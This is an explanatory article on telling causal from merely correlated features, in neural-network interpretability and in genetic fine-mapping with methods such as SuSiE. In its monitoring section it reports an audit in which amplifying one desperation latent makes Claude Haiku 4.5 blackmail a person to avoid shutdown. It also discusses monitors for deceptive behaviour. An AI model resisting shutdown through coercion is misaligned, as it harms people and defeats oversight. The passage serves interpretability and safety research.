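# Telling causal features from merely correlated ones inside neural networks

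## What is the difference between a feature that causes a behaviour and one that tracks it?

A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted by training, not from rules a person wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a network's internal computations to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers often begin by running the network on inputs where it shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request or inventing a fact, and on inputs where it does not, then looking for internal quantities that differ between the two. They usually find many, but only some help produce the behaviour. The others, called bystanders, vary with the behaviour because they respond to the same thing in the input, and changing them would not change the output.

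Human geneticists have a similar problem. People who inherit one DNA variant tend to inherit its neighbours too, so a whole stretch of the genome can correlate with a disease when only one variant in it contributes to it. Geneticists narrow down the candidates with statistical methods known as fine-mapping. In a neural network, researchers can also change internal values directly. How far fine-mapping methods could help there depends first on what "cause" means in a network.

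### Activations, features, latents and probes

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which read text as a string of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and predict the next token. The network has a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components of a transformer. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), made of simple units called neurons, process each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per position. Given "The capital of France is", it computes a new vector at the position of "France" after each layer.

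A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the activations represent, usually as a direction. If text in Arabic script shifts the activation vector along some fixed arrow, then the distance along that arrow measures how strongly Arabic script is present. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the idea as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

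where x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature on the input at hand.

A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so few of them interfere at any one time. The drawback is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

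A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns x into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, using the rule f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results to rebuild x. The SAE is trained to rebuild x accurately while keeping the sum of the strengths small. Each entry in the resulting dictionary is called a latent. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers prefer this term because "feature" has come to mean several things.

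Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. It was not active on the prefix "al-" ("the"), which activated a different latent. Because an SAE is trained only on the network's activations and not on its output, Bricken and colleagues allowed that a latent might reflect a pattern in the text that doesn't affect what the network does. When they ablated the Arabic latent, setting its strength to zero while the model ran, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

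To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, labels a set of inputs for it, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the activations, that predicts the label. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe at each layer of Gemma 2-2B, using 50 questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, the probes separated the two groups perfectly.

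### Two latents for green

When asked "What is the color of grass?", a language model answers "Green". Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, looked for what produces that answer. As their dictionary they used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents stand in for the MLP neurons. Several latents for green were active, and two of them were hard to tell apart because they fired on the same token, sat in similar middle layers, responded most strongly to similar texts, and promoted nearly the same output words. Suppressing one of the two changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it as "Green".

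The two latents connect to different latents later in the network. The one that made no difference connects mainly to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character strings that specify colours on web pages. The one that affected the answer connects to latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The same property of the prompt activates both, but only the second lies on the path to a one-word answer. When the prompt was instead "What is the hex value of green?", suppressing the colour-code latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

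Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike latents, each with one member that changes the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A perfect ranking scores 0, and blind guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw the texts that most strongly activate each latent, which is the standard way of describing one, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance at identifying the latent that changes the answer. When it also saw the output words and the downstream connections, it scored 0.355. The sample is small and deliberately hard, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

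### Prediction, information and control

A correlation between an activation and a behaviour suggests three claims that are easy to confuse: that one can predict the behaviour from the activation, that the activation carries information about the behaviour, and that changing the activation would change the behaviour.

How well activations predict a behaviour depends on the predictive model and the data it uses. An activation that reliably indicates that a behaviour has happened can still be a poor predictor that it is about to happen. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), probes trained only on activations from finished answers were much worse at forecasting what a model was about to do than probes trained on activations from all the sentences of its responses. The gap appeared for every behaviour tested.

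Saying that activations carry information about something means that it could be predicted from them, without specifying the predictor. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the everyday sense, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. The formal version is mutual information, which is above zero whenever learning one quantity changes the odds of the other. This is a low bar, because a network computes its activations from the input text. They can hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, they hold exactly as much. A layer then "contains" the grammar in the same sense as the printed page does. Layers differ in how easily a simple probe can extract it. Some philosophers want "represents" to mean more than this,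 and *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding (2023) under which the system must also use the information to perform its task.

Showing that a model uses a feature requires an experiment. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe an example from BERT, an early language model. A linear probe can read each word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

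Galeone and colleagues found a sharper split between detecting a behaviour and controlling it. Gemma 2-2B made up answers to about 70% of their questions about invented things, even though its activations cleanly separated invented things from real ones. The direction joining the two groups' average activations separates them perfectly, but using it to push activations towards "invented" made refusals rarer. An SAE latent that fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals at up to fifty times its strength. Adding a direction built from the output weights of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", cut fabrication to about 40%. For a different behaviour in the same model, whether a JSON answer comes wrapped in code-fence marks, one direction both detected the behaviour and controlled it.

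Galeone and colleagues concluded that the angle between directions does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable, so someone has to make the edit to find out whether a feature causes the behaviour or only tracks it. For the invented entities, the cosine between the cautious-word direction and one built to produce refusals was 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and about 0.02 is typical of two unrelated ones. Even that slight agreement may be an artefact of the word lists. Both directions are averages over short lists, which share "I" and "The" on matching sides and "It" on opposite sides. If the word vectors were equally long and mutually perpendicular, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

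### What "causes" means inside a network

For a network, the workable meaning of "causes" is the effect of a specified intervention. Choose an edit to the activations, a set of prompts, and a score m for the output. Then

effect = average over the prompts of [m(output with the edit) − m(output without it)].

Lindsey and colleagues give a clear example of features that cause a behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed a group of latents for Texas and activated a group for California, the output became "Sacramento".

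Whether a feature counts as a cause can depend on the edit, the prompts and the score. The size of the edit matters. The direction that controls code fences had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and removed the fences from every answer above 3.5. The position of the edit matters too. Lindsey and colleagues had the same model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there, while activating a latent for "green", changed the prediction for the final word, but the same edit at other token positions had no effect. The result can also depend on the prompt. The colour-code latent is a cause when the question is about hex values but only a correlate when the question is about grass.

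Whether a feature counts as causal also depends on how its effect is measured. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a latent that fires on the word "primary", and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. The latent is causal if any change in the output counts, but not if the effect has to be fluent text about the concept. A claim such as "this latent causes refusal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the edit, the prompts and the measurement.

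### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, sorts questions into a hierarchy in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Its levels, from lowest to highest, are association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates them with medical examples. What a symptom tells us about a disease is a question of association, written p(y | x). Whether taking an aspirin will stop my headache is a question of intervention, written p(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone set x instead of just observing it. Whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache is a counterfactual question, because it concerns the outcome under a different x, given what actually happened. Evidence from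 one level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one.

A feature can track a behaviour without causing it, mainly because of confounding. An early layer may detect that a request is dangerous and pass that signal both to the activation under study and, by a separate route, to the components that produce the refusal. The activation then predicts refusal very well but doesn't contribute to it. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example to show what each kind of evidence supports.

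| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
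| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in that run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

Probes and descriptions of when a latent fires provide evidence at the level of association. Ablation, steering (adding a multiple of a direction while the model runs) and activation patching (copying in an activation from another run) provide evidence at the level of intervention. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching does not reach the counterfactual level, which also requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed in a replay of the run.

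For some questions this standard seems too strict. Unlike a patient, a network can be rerun under the same conditions with one activation changed, provided the prompt and random seed were kept. The network's code determines everything else. The standard is more reasonable when the question is about a concept. Nobody can say what the model would have written "without the idea of danger" before establishing which activations make up that idea and which belong to something else.

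Papers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 assign one level to the method behind each claim in 50 interpretability papers and another to the claim's language. Of 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used language at least one level above the method. Typically, a paper described a patching result with a verb such as "encodes", or wrote "the circuit" where the evidence supported only "a circuit". The 53.5% figure is uncertain, because seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately, and it falls to 47% if conventional phrases are treated as harmless. It also measures how strongly a reader could take the wording, not how many of the findings are wrong.

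### Monitoring and control

A monitor inside a network can detect a behaviour from a feature that tracks it without causing it, just as a smoke detector detects fire from smoke. Sharkey and colleagues note that it may be hard to separate features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it, but that a correlational method which flags both will still help to catch the mechanisms. The correlation must, however, still hold when the monitor is in use. Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily learn a correlation that holds only by chance in its training data, so Sharkey and colleagues want probes tested on data unlike their training data.

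Steering a model takes more than a latent that activates on the right tokens. Arad and colleagues gave each latent two scores. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are also among the 20 output tokens its direction favours. The output score measures how far those favoured tokens rose when they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Few latents scored high on both. In the early layers of two Gemma 2 models, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and in the late layers the pattern reversed. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result on AxBench, a steering benchmark, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger model and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the lower scores that AxBench's creators had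 reported for SAEs, so the selection accounts for only part of it.

Editing is even more demanding. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier needs only a representation in which the two classes remain linearly separable, and steering may work with a subspace that holds several related concepts. Changing one piece of stored knowledge, however, requires isolating the individual element.

Goel and colleagues describe an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5 that used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally refuses to exploit this. The researchers found several latents related to desperation and amplified each in turn. Amplifying one made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others, whose connections led to features for discussing desperation, had no effect. A monitor could reasonably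 watch all of these latents and accept some false alarms, but someone trying to explain the blackmail, or to prevent it by editing the model, would need to know which latent caused it.

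## How do geneticists separate a causal variant from its correlated neighbours?

Geneticists cannot change one position in a living person's genome to see whether that person falls ill, so most of what they know about which DNA variants cause disease began as a correlation. Fine-mapping estimates the probability that each correlated variant contributes to the disease.

### Association studies and linkage disequilibrium

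At most variants, two versions of the DNA are in circulation. Everyone inherits one copy of the genome from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of the less common version, and that count is the person's genotype at the variant. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers record the genotypes of many thousands of people, often at millions of variants, together with a trait such as height or a diagnosis. They then take the variants one at a time and fit a regression,

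trait = constant + b × genotype + adjustments + noise,

where the adjustments cover age, sex and ancestry. The slope b is the average change in the trait per copy. Dividing its estimate by its standard error gives a z-score, which measures how far the estimate lies from zero relative to the noise. With so many tests, chance alone would produce plenty of apparent hits, so geneticists usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, as Wang and Huang (2022), in *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*, explain.

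Neighbouring variants are correlated because parents usually pass them on together. When an egg or sperm cell forms, the parent's two copies of a chromosome exchange long segments. These exchanges seldom separate positions that are close together, so the versions at those positions stay together for many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium (LD) and measure it with the ordinary correlation coefficient r. In *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, Spector and Janson (2022) analysed data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, in which more than 40% of variants were at least 99% correlated with a nearby one.

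A single causal variant can therefore make hundreds or thousands of its neighbours associated with the trait. According to Wang and Huang, a GWAS is designed to find regions of the genome, and finding the responsible variant within a region is a separate task.

### Why the strongest association can be the wrong variant

The variant with the strongest association, known as the lead variant, is the obvious candidate, but it is not always the causal one. It would be if the region had one causal variant and the data were unlimited. *The Decay of Disease Association with Declining Linkage Disequilibrium* shows that the chi-squared statistic for association at a neighbour is r² times the one at the causal site, so every neighbour has a weaker association. In a finite sample, noise can reverse the order. *A catalog of GWAS fine-mapping efforts in autoimmune disease* reports a simulation of a favourable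 study, with 50,000 people, a fairly large effect and short stretches of LD, in which the lead variant was the causal one only 70% of the time.

Wang and Huang constructed a toy case in which testing variants one at a time favours the wrong one, and more data would not help. They generated 300 artificial samples with two causal variants, each with a true effect of 10, and a third variant that had no effect but often occurred with one or the other. In these tests, the causal variants had estimated effects of 5.8 and 5.3, while the non-causal variant had an estimated effect of 7.8 and the smallest p-value.

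A non-causal variant can show a stronger association with a trait than either of two causal variants it is correlated with. Suppose every variant is scaled to have variance 1, and the two causal variants are uncorrelated with each other and have the same effect b. Each causal variant then shows an association of b. A non-causal variant with correlation r to both gets rb from each, or 2rb in total, which is larger than b whenever r is above 0.5. With a larger sample, the non-causal variant still ranks first, and the wrong answer looks more certain.

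Causal variants can also mask each other's effects. In Wang and Huang's other example, two causal variants had strong effects in opposite directions and a correlation of 0.73. People who carried one usually carried the other, so the effects largely cancelled. With 200 samples, the p-values were 0.06 and 0.007, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

A common remedy is to add the lead variant to the regression, test all the others again, and repeat until nothing significant remains. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants*, show how this goes wrong in an example with five variants, of which numbers 3 and 5 are causal. Number 4 correlates with both and has the smallest p-value, so the procedure selects it first. The procedure then adds number 5 and stops, because number 4 already accounts for the signal from number 3. The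 result contains one causal variant and one non-causal one, and does not show that the choice between 3 and 4 was close.

### One causal variant: from z-scores to a credible set

The calculation is simplest when a region is known to contain exactly one causal variant. Each variant then corresponds to the hypothesis that it is the causal one, and Bayes' theorem can compare these hypotheses.

Suppose the regression for one variant gives an estimated effect b̂ with standard error s. If the true effect is zero, b̂ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². If the variant is causal, its true effect is some unknown number, and a simple assumption is that such effects are themselves normally distributed around zero with variance σ². The estimate then has variance s² + σ², because the noise is added to the spread of true effects. The Bayes factor is the probability density of the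 observed b̂ under the second description divided by its density under the first. Writing z for b̂/s, it simplifies to

BF = √(s² / (σ² + s²)) × exp( (z²/2) × σ² / (σ² + s²) ).

Jon Wakefield, a statistician, published this approximation in 2007 and 2009. *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Cox Proportional Hazards Model* (Yang, Tayeb and colleagues, 2025) gives it in the form used here. The square root is a penalty for allowing an effect, because a wide range of possible effects spreads the predicted probability over more outcomes. The exponential increases the support for an effect when the z-score is large. The only data required are the effect estimate and its standard error, so a researcher can compute the approximation from published results without access to anyone's genotypes. If only one variant has an effect, the researcher doesn't need the correlations between variants either.

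The next step turns the Bayes factors into probabilities. If πⱼ is the prior probability that variant j is the causal one, its posterior inclusion probability (PIP) is

PIPⱼ = πⱼBFⱼ / (π₁BF₁ + π₂BF₂ + … ).

With equal priors, a variant's posterior inclusion probability (PIP) is its share of the total Bayes factor across variants. To form a 95% credible set, geneticists rank the variants by PIP and include them from the highest down until their PIPs sum to more than 0.95. Wang and Huang credit this step and the term "credible set" to a 2012 paper by Maller and colleagues.

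Suppose three variables, A, B and C, are measured in 1,000 samples. Only A affects the outcome, and an increase of one standard deviation in A raises the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations. B has a correlation of 0.95 with A, and C has a correlation of 0.5. The standard error s is about 1/√1000, so s² is about 0.001 and A's expected z-score is 0.2 × √1000, or 6.32. The expected z-scores for B and C are 0.95 and 0.5 times that. With a prior effect variance σ² of 0.04, σ²/(σ² + s²) is 0.976 and √(s²/(σ² + s²)) is 0.156.

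| Variable | Correlation with A | Expected z | z² | Bayes factor | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.32 | 40 | 47 million | 0.87 |
| B | 0.95 | 6.01 | 36.1 | 6.9 million | 0.13 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.16 | 10 | 21 | 0.0000004 |

A's posterior probability is below 0.95, so the credible set contains both A and B. It excludes C, although C's z-score of 3.16 would count as significant in most fields if someone had tested C alone.

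These results assume that both z-scores equal their expected values. In an actual sample, both are noisy and their noise is correlated at 0.95, so the difference between A's z-score and B's has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.32. B therefore has the higher z-score in about 16% of samples. Someone who always picks the strongest association would be wrong that often, and nothing in the output would indicate the error.

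The size of the credible set depends on the correlation between A and B and on the amount of data. With 4,000 samples, A's PIP rises above 0.999 and the set contains only A. If B's correlation with A were 0.99, 1,000 samples would give A a PIP of only 0.60. If the correlation were exactly 1, A and B would split the probability evenly regardless of the amount of data.

The result also depends on the prior. The data favour A over B by a factor of 6.7, so a researcher who had reason to think B seven times likelier from the start would end up slightly preferring B. Geneticists deliberately give a higher prior to variants that change a protein or lie in a stretch of DNA known to regulate genes. The model also assumes that one of the candidates is causal, so the PIPs always add up to 1.

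### Several causal variants: SuSiE

Many regions contain more than one causal variant, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical. A region with 1,000 variants has about 167 million combinations of up to three. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), which avoids checking every combination by repeating the one-variant calculation.

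Their example has four variables. Variables 1 and 2 are identical, as are 3 and 4, and only 1 and 4 have true effects. No regression can tell which variable in each pair has the effect, but with enough data it should be possible to conclude that 1 or 2 has one and that 3 or 4 does too. Most standard methods do not report this. The elastic net, a popular form of penalized regression, selects all four variables. Methods that control the false discovery rate (FDR) variable by variable select none, because the evidence for any single variable is too weak. Even the correct posterior inclusion probabilities (PIPs), 0.5 for each variable, do not show which variables are alternatives to each other, whereas the credible sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} show this exactly.

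Wang and colleagues define a 95% credible set as one with at least a 95% probability of containing at least one variable with a non-zero effect, and they report as many such sets as the data support. Some older methods, as Li and Zhou recount, instead reported one set meant to contain every causal variant in the region. Finite data can never rule out a tiny effect somewhere, so Wang and colleagues consider the older goal out of reach without strong assumptions. For the same reason, a variable outside every credible set may still have an effect.

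SuSiE is a multiple regression, y = Xb + e, where y holds the outcomes, X the variables and e the noise. It writes the list of coefficients b as a sum of L lists,

b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L,

each with exactly one non-zero entry. The user chooses L, often 10. The fitting procedure then runs as follows.

1. Set all L effects to zero.
2. Take the first effect. Subtract from y everything that the other effects currently explain, and apply the one-variant calculation to what is left. This gives a probability for each variable and an estimated size for its effect if it is the one.
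3. Multiply each probability by its estimated size. The products become the current version of the first effect.
4. Do the same for the second effect, the third, and so on up to L.
5. Go round again until the numbers stop changing.

SuSiE averages over the plausible variables at each step, whereas the stepwise procedure selects one. If two variables are equally plausible, each receives half the effect, and the calculation for the next effect starts from that average. SuSiE also revises its earlier estimates in later rounds. In one simulated region with 1,000 variants, two variants had effects, but a third variant with no effect had the strongest association. After one round, the credible set contained the third variant and neither of the two with effects. After ten rounds, there were two credible sets, one of three variants and one of 37. Each contained one of the variants with an effect,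 and neither contained the variant with the strongest association.

The procedure approximates the full posterior distribution by one in which the L effects are independent, and each update brings the approximation closer. It can still stop at a poor answer that no single update improves. Wang and colleagues seldom saw this in genetic simulations, but they did when they used SuSiE to find where the average of a series jumps.

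Each of the L effects has its own list of probabilities, and so its own credible set. A variable's overall PIP is the probability that at least one of the L effects belongs to it, 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_L), where each α is the variable's probability for one effect.

Geneticists don't know the number of causal variants in advance, so L is usually too large, and the surplus effects have no signal left to fit. Suppose someone fits two effects to A, B and C. The first effect splits its probability between A and B, as before. The remaining signal gives all three variables z-scores below 0.25, so the second effect assigns each a probability of about a third, and its 95% credible set includes all three. SuSiE removes uninformative sets like this with a purity filter. Purity is the smallest absolute correlation between any two members of a set, and Wang and colleagues discard sets with a purity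 below 0.5. If B and C are related only through A, their correlation is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, so the filter removes the second set. The threshold is arbitrary, but in their simulations nearly all sets had a purity either above 0.95 or below 0.05.

A surplus effect also inflates the PIPs. With 1,000 variants, it adds about 0.001 to each PIP, which hardly matters, but with three it would give C a PIP of about 0.33. Estimating the prior variance σ² separately for each effect largely prevents this, because the estimate for a surplus effect falls to zero or nearly zero.

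In simulations with three causal variants, SuSiE took 0.64 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes for CAVIAR, which tries every combination. *Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) extended SuSiE to run on published z-scores and LD estimated from a reference group of people, so researchers can use it without anyone's individual data.

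### How often the probabilities are right

A method is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten variants with a PIP of 0.9 are causal and 95% of the 95% credible sets contain a causal variant. Wang and colleagues tested calibration on real genotypes from 574 people with simulated outcomes, so they knew which variants were causal.

| Variants with a true effect | Credible sets that contain one | True effects captured by a set | Median size of a set |
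|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 4 |
| 3 | 93% | 52% | 6 |
| 4 | 92% | 45% | 6 |
| 5 | 90% | 37% | 7 |

As the number of effects grows, coverage falls slightly below the nominal 95%, but the share of effects that SuSiE finds falls far more steeply. A reported set is therefore fairly reliable in these simulations, but the sets may not account for every effect. The simulations also favour SuSiE because their outcomes follow the same sort of model that it fits, a sum of a few normally distributed effects.

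Real data give worse results. Nobody knows the true causal variants for most traits, so Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, checked whether findings held up in a larger sample. They fine-mapped ten traits in 100,000 UK Biobank participants, then repeated the analysis in the full group of 366,000. Of the variants with a PIP above 0.9 in the smaller sample, 15% fell below 0.1 in the larger one with SuSiE, and 12% did with FINEMAP, another popular method. If the PIPs had been well calibrated, about 2% of the findings would have been false. The variants that failed to replicate were also less likely to lie in parts of the genome with a known function, which suggests that many were false positives.

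To find out why, Cui and colleagues simulated data that violated several of the methods' assumptions at once, and varied how much of the heritability came from many small effects beyond the few that the methods are designed to find. Those small effects were the main cause. When they accounted for 75% of the heritability, only about 80% of variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, although the PIPs implied 97%. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, also found that SuSiE and FINEMAP overstate high PIPs. Even the simulation they call sparse had about 10,000 causal variants across the genome. The PIPs from a method that fits the whole genome at once, and estimates the number and size of effects from the data, stayed close to the true rates.

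Pooling studies causes another problem. Large genetic studies often combine cohorts that measured different variants, with different equipment, in people of different ancestries. The combined z-scores may not fit any single pattern of LD, and the software may treat the mismatch as evidence of another causal variant. Kanai, Elzur and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis fine-mapping is often miscalibrated at single-variant resolution*, built a check for such inconsistencies. It flagged about two-thirds of the fine-mapped regions in a pooled study of 14 diseases, according to CGM's *SLALOM suggests caution with meta-analysis fine-mapping interpretation* (2022). A flagged result is suspect but not necessarily wrong. In simulations, though, *FINEMAP-miss* found that FINEMAP was severely miscalibrated when some of the pooled studies lacked some of the variants. Filling in the missing statistics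 largely fixed this in the smaller of the two simulated samples.

The purity filter offers little protection against errors of this kind. Purity measures only how correlated the variants in a set are with each other, and non-causal variants can be very highly correlated. The Stephens Lab, which developed SuSiE, gives a worked example in its guide *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf*, where raising the purity threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removed some false credible sets but not all of them.

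### What justifies calling the result causal

Strictly, a posterior inclusion probability (PIP) is the probability that a coefficient in a regression is not zero. The same mathematics would apply to share prices or survey answers, where few people would take a non-zero coefficient as proof of a cause. Geneticists have more reason to interpret a non-zero coefficient as causal because of facts about inheritance, which are independent of the statistics.

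One advantage geneticists have is that people receive their genotypes at conception, before they have any disease, diet or occupation. A disease can change a person's weight or blood chemistry but not the variants they inherited, so when a variant and a trait are associated, it is very unlikely that the trait caused the variant.

Inheritance also works much like a randomized experiment within a family. At each position, a parent passes on one of two copies, almost at random, so siblings differ in their genotypes for reasons unrelated to their upbringing or neighbourhood. Most association studies, however, compare people from different families, which gives weaker protection against confounding. If a variant is common in a group that also eats differently, it will correlate with the effects of the diet. Researchers adjust for ancestry to prevent this, but Aw, Jin and colleagues (2023), in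 *The impact of stability considerations on genetic fine-mapping*, note that the adjustment may leave some confounding. They tried a different approach, which favours variants that recur when researchers analyse different populations separately. In simulations neither approach beat the other overall, but the variants on which both agreed were more often causal.

A child inherits long stretches of chromosome at random from each parent, so one who receives a causal variant nearly always receives its neighbours too. Geneticists can therefore use random inheritance to conclude that something in a stretch of DNA affects the trait, but identifying which variant is responsible still depends on fine-mapping and its assumptions.

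Fine-mapping also needs the causal variant to be among those measured. Suppose the researchers in the example had never recorded A. B and C would have the same z-scores as before, but B's PIP would be above 0.9999 and the 95% credible set would contain only B. This wrong answer would look far more certain than the correct one did when A was included. Geneticists can guard against this unusually well because the genome is finite and they can sequence it. Some variants are still left out because they are rare, hard to measure or missing from one of the pooled studies, and Li and Zhou warn that PIPs lose their meaning when a causal variant is among them. Cui and colleagues found that routine quality filters did not noticeably harm calibration in their simulations, so the danger seems to depend on how many causal variants are missing and which variants remain to act as proxies for them.

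Studying several populations can separate variants that are indistinguishable in one. LD reflects a population's history, so the neighbours correlated with a variant differ between populations, while the variant's biological effect is usually the same. Wang and Huang describe an idealized case in which data from one population cannot distinguish a variant from a neighbour, so each has a PIP of 0.5. In a second population, the same variant is indistinguishable from a different neighbour, and in a third, from yet another. Since only that variant is a candidate in all three populations, it is the likely causal one.

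### From a credible set to a mechanism

Under good conditions, fine-mapping can narrow an association to a single variant. For inflammatory bowel disease, Wang and Huang count 42 associations that researchers have narrowed to five variants or fewer, 18 of them to just one. Several of those variants change the protein made by the *NOD2* gene. But most associations lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, where even a PIP near 1 does not explain what the variant does.

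Laboratory experiments can fill that gap. Li and Zhou describe a study of blood traits that fine-mapped variants to 543 stretches of DNA thought to regulate genes. When the researchers disrupted these stretches in cells, they found that 134 controlled an identifiable gene. Laboratory results and fine-mapping do not always agree. In a study of psychiatric disorders, a laboratory test in neural cells found 683 variants that altered gene activity. Three fine-mapping methods all included 198 of these variants in credible sets, but 438 were in none. A variant that affects a gene in a dish may not affect the disease in a person, so the mismatch does not by itself count against fine-mapping.

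The best-known case of tracing an association to its mechanism concerns body weight. Variants in the gene *FTO* have the strongest association with obesity of any common variants. Dozens of them are in strong LD, and all lie in introns, the parts of a gene that do not code for protein. Because the variants are inside *FTO*, researchers at first assumed that they worked by changing *FTO* itself.

In 2014 Smemo and colleagues reported, in *Obesity-associated variants within FTO form long-range functional connections with IRX3*, that this stretch of DNA physically touches the control region of another gene, *IRX3*, about half a million base pairs away. In human brain samples, the obesity-linked variants were associated with differences in the activity of *IRX3* but not *FTO*. Mice without *IRX3* weighed 25 to 30% less than normal.

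Claussnitzer and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, then singled out one variant, rs1421085, where some people have the DNA letter C instead of T. The T version forms part of a site where a protein called ARID5B attaches and keeps a nearby genetic switch off. The protein doesn't attach properly to the C version, and in cells that are developing into fat cells, the activity of *IRX3* and its neighbour *IRX5* doubles. More of those cells then store energy instead of burning it as heat. The researchers used CRISPR gene editing to change the C back to T in developing fat cells from a patient. The activity of both genes fell, and heat production rose about sevenfold.

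That edit is strong evidence that the variant matters, because everything else in the cells' DNA stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the variant is the only one that matters. In *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (2021), Sobreira and colleagues found that several variants in this region, which people inherit together, each alter switches for the same two genes, in the brain as well as in fat. This would have been very hard to discover from association data. When two causal variants nearly always occur in the same people, their effects look like one larger effect, and SuSiE would divide the probability between them as if only one could be responsible.

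## Can fine-mapping be run on a network's activations?

SuSiE needs a table with one row per observation, one column per candidate cause, and an outcome for each row. A researcher can build such a table from a language model, with prompts as rows and latents as columns, so the software will run, but it is less clear whether the resulting probabilities would be meaningful. No published study appears to have used SuSiE or credible sets on a network's internal activations, so whether they are depends mostly on how well the method's assumptions hold for activations.

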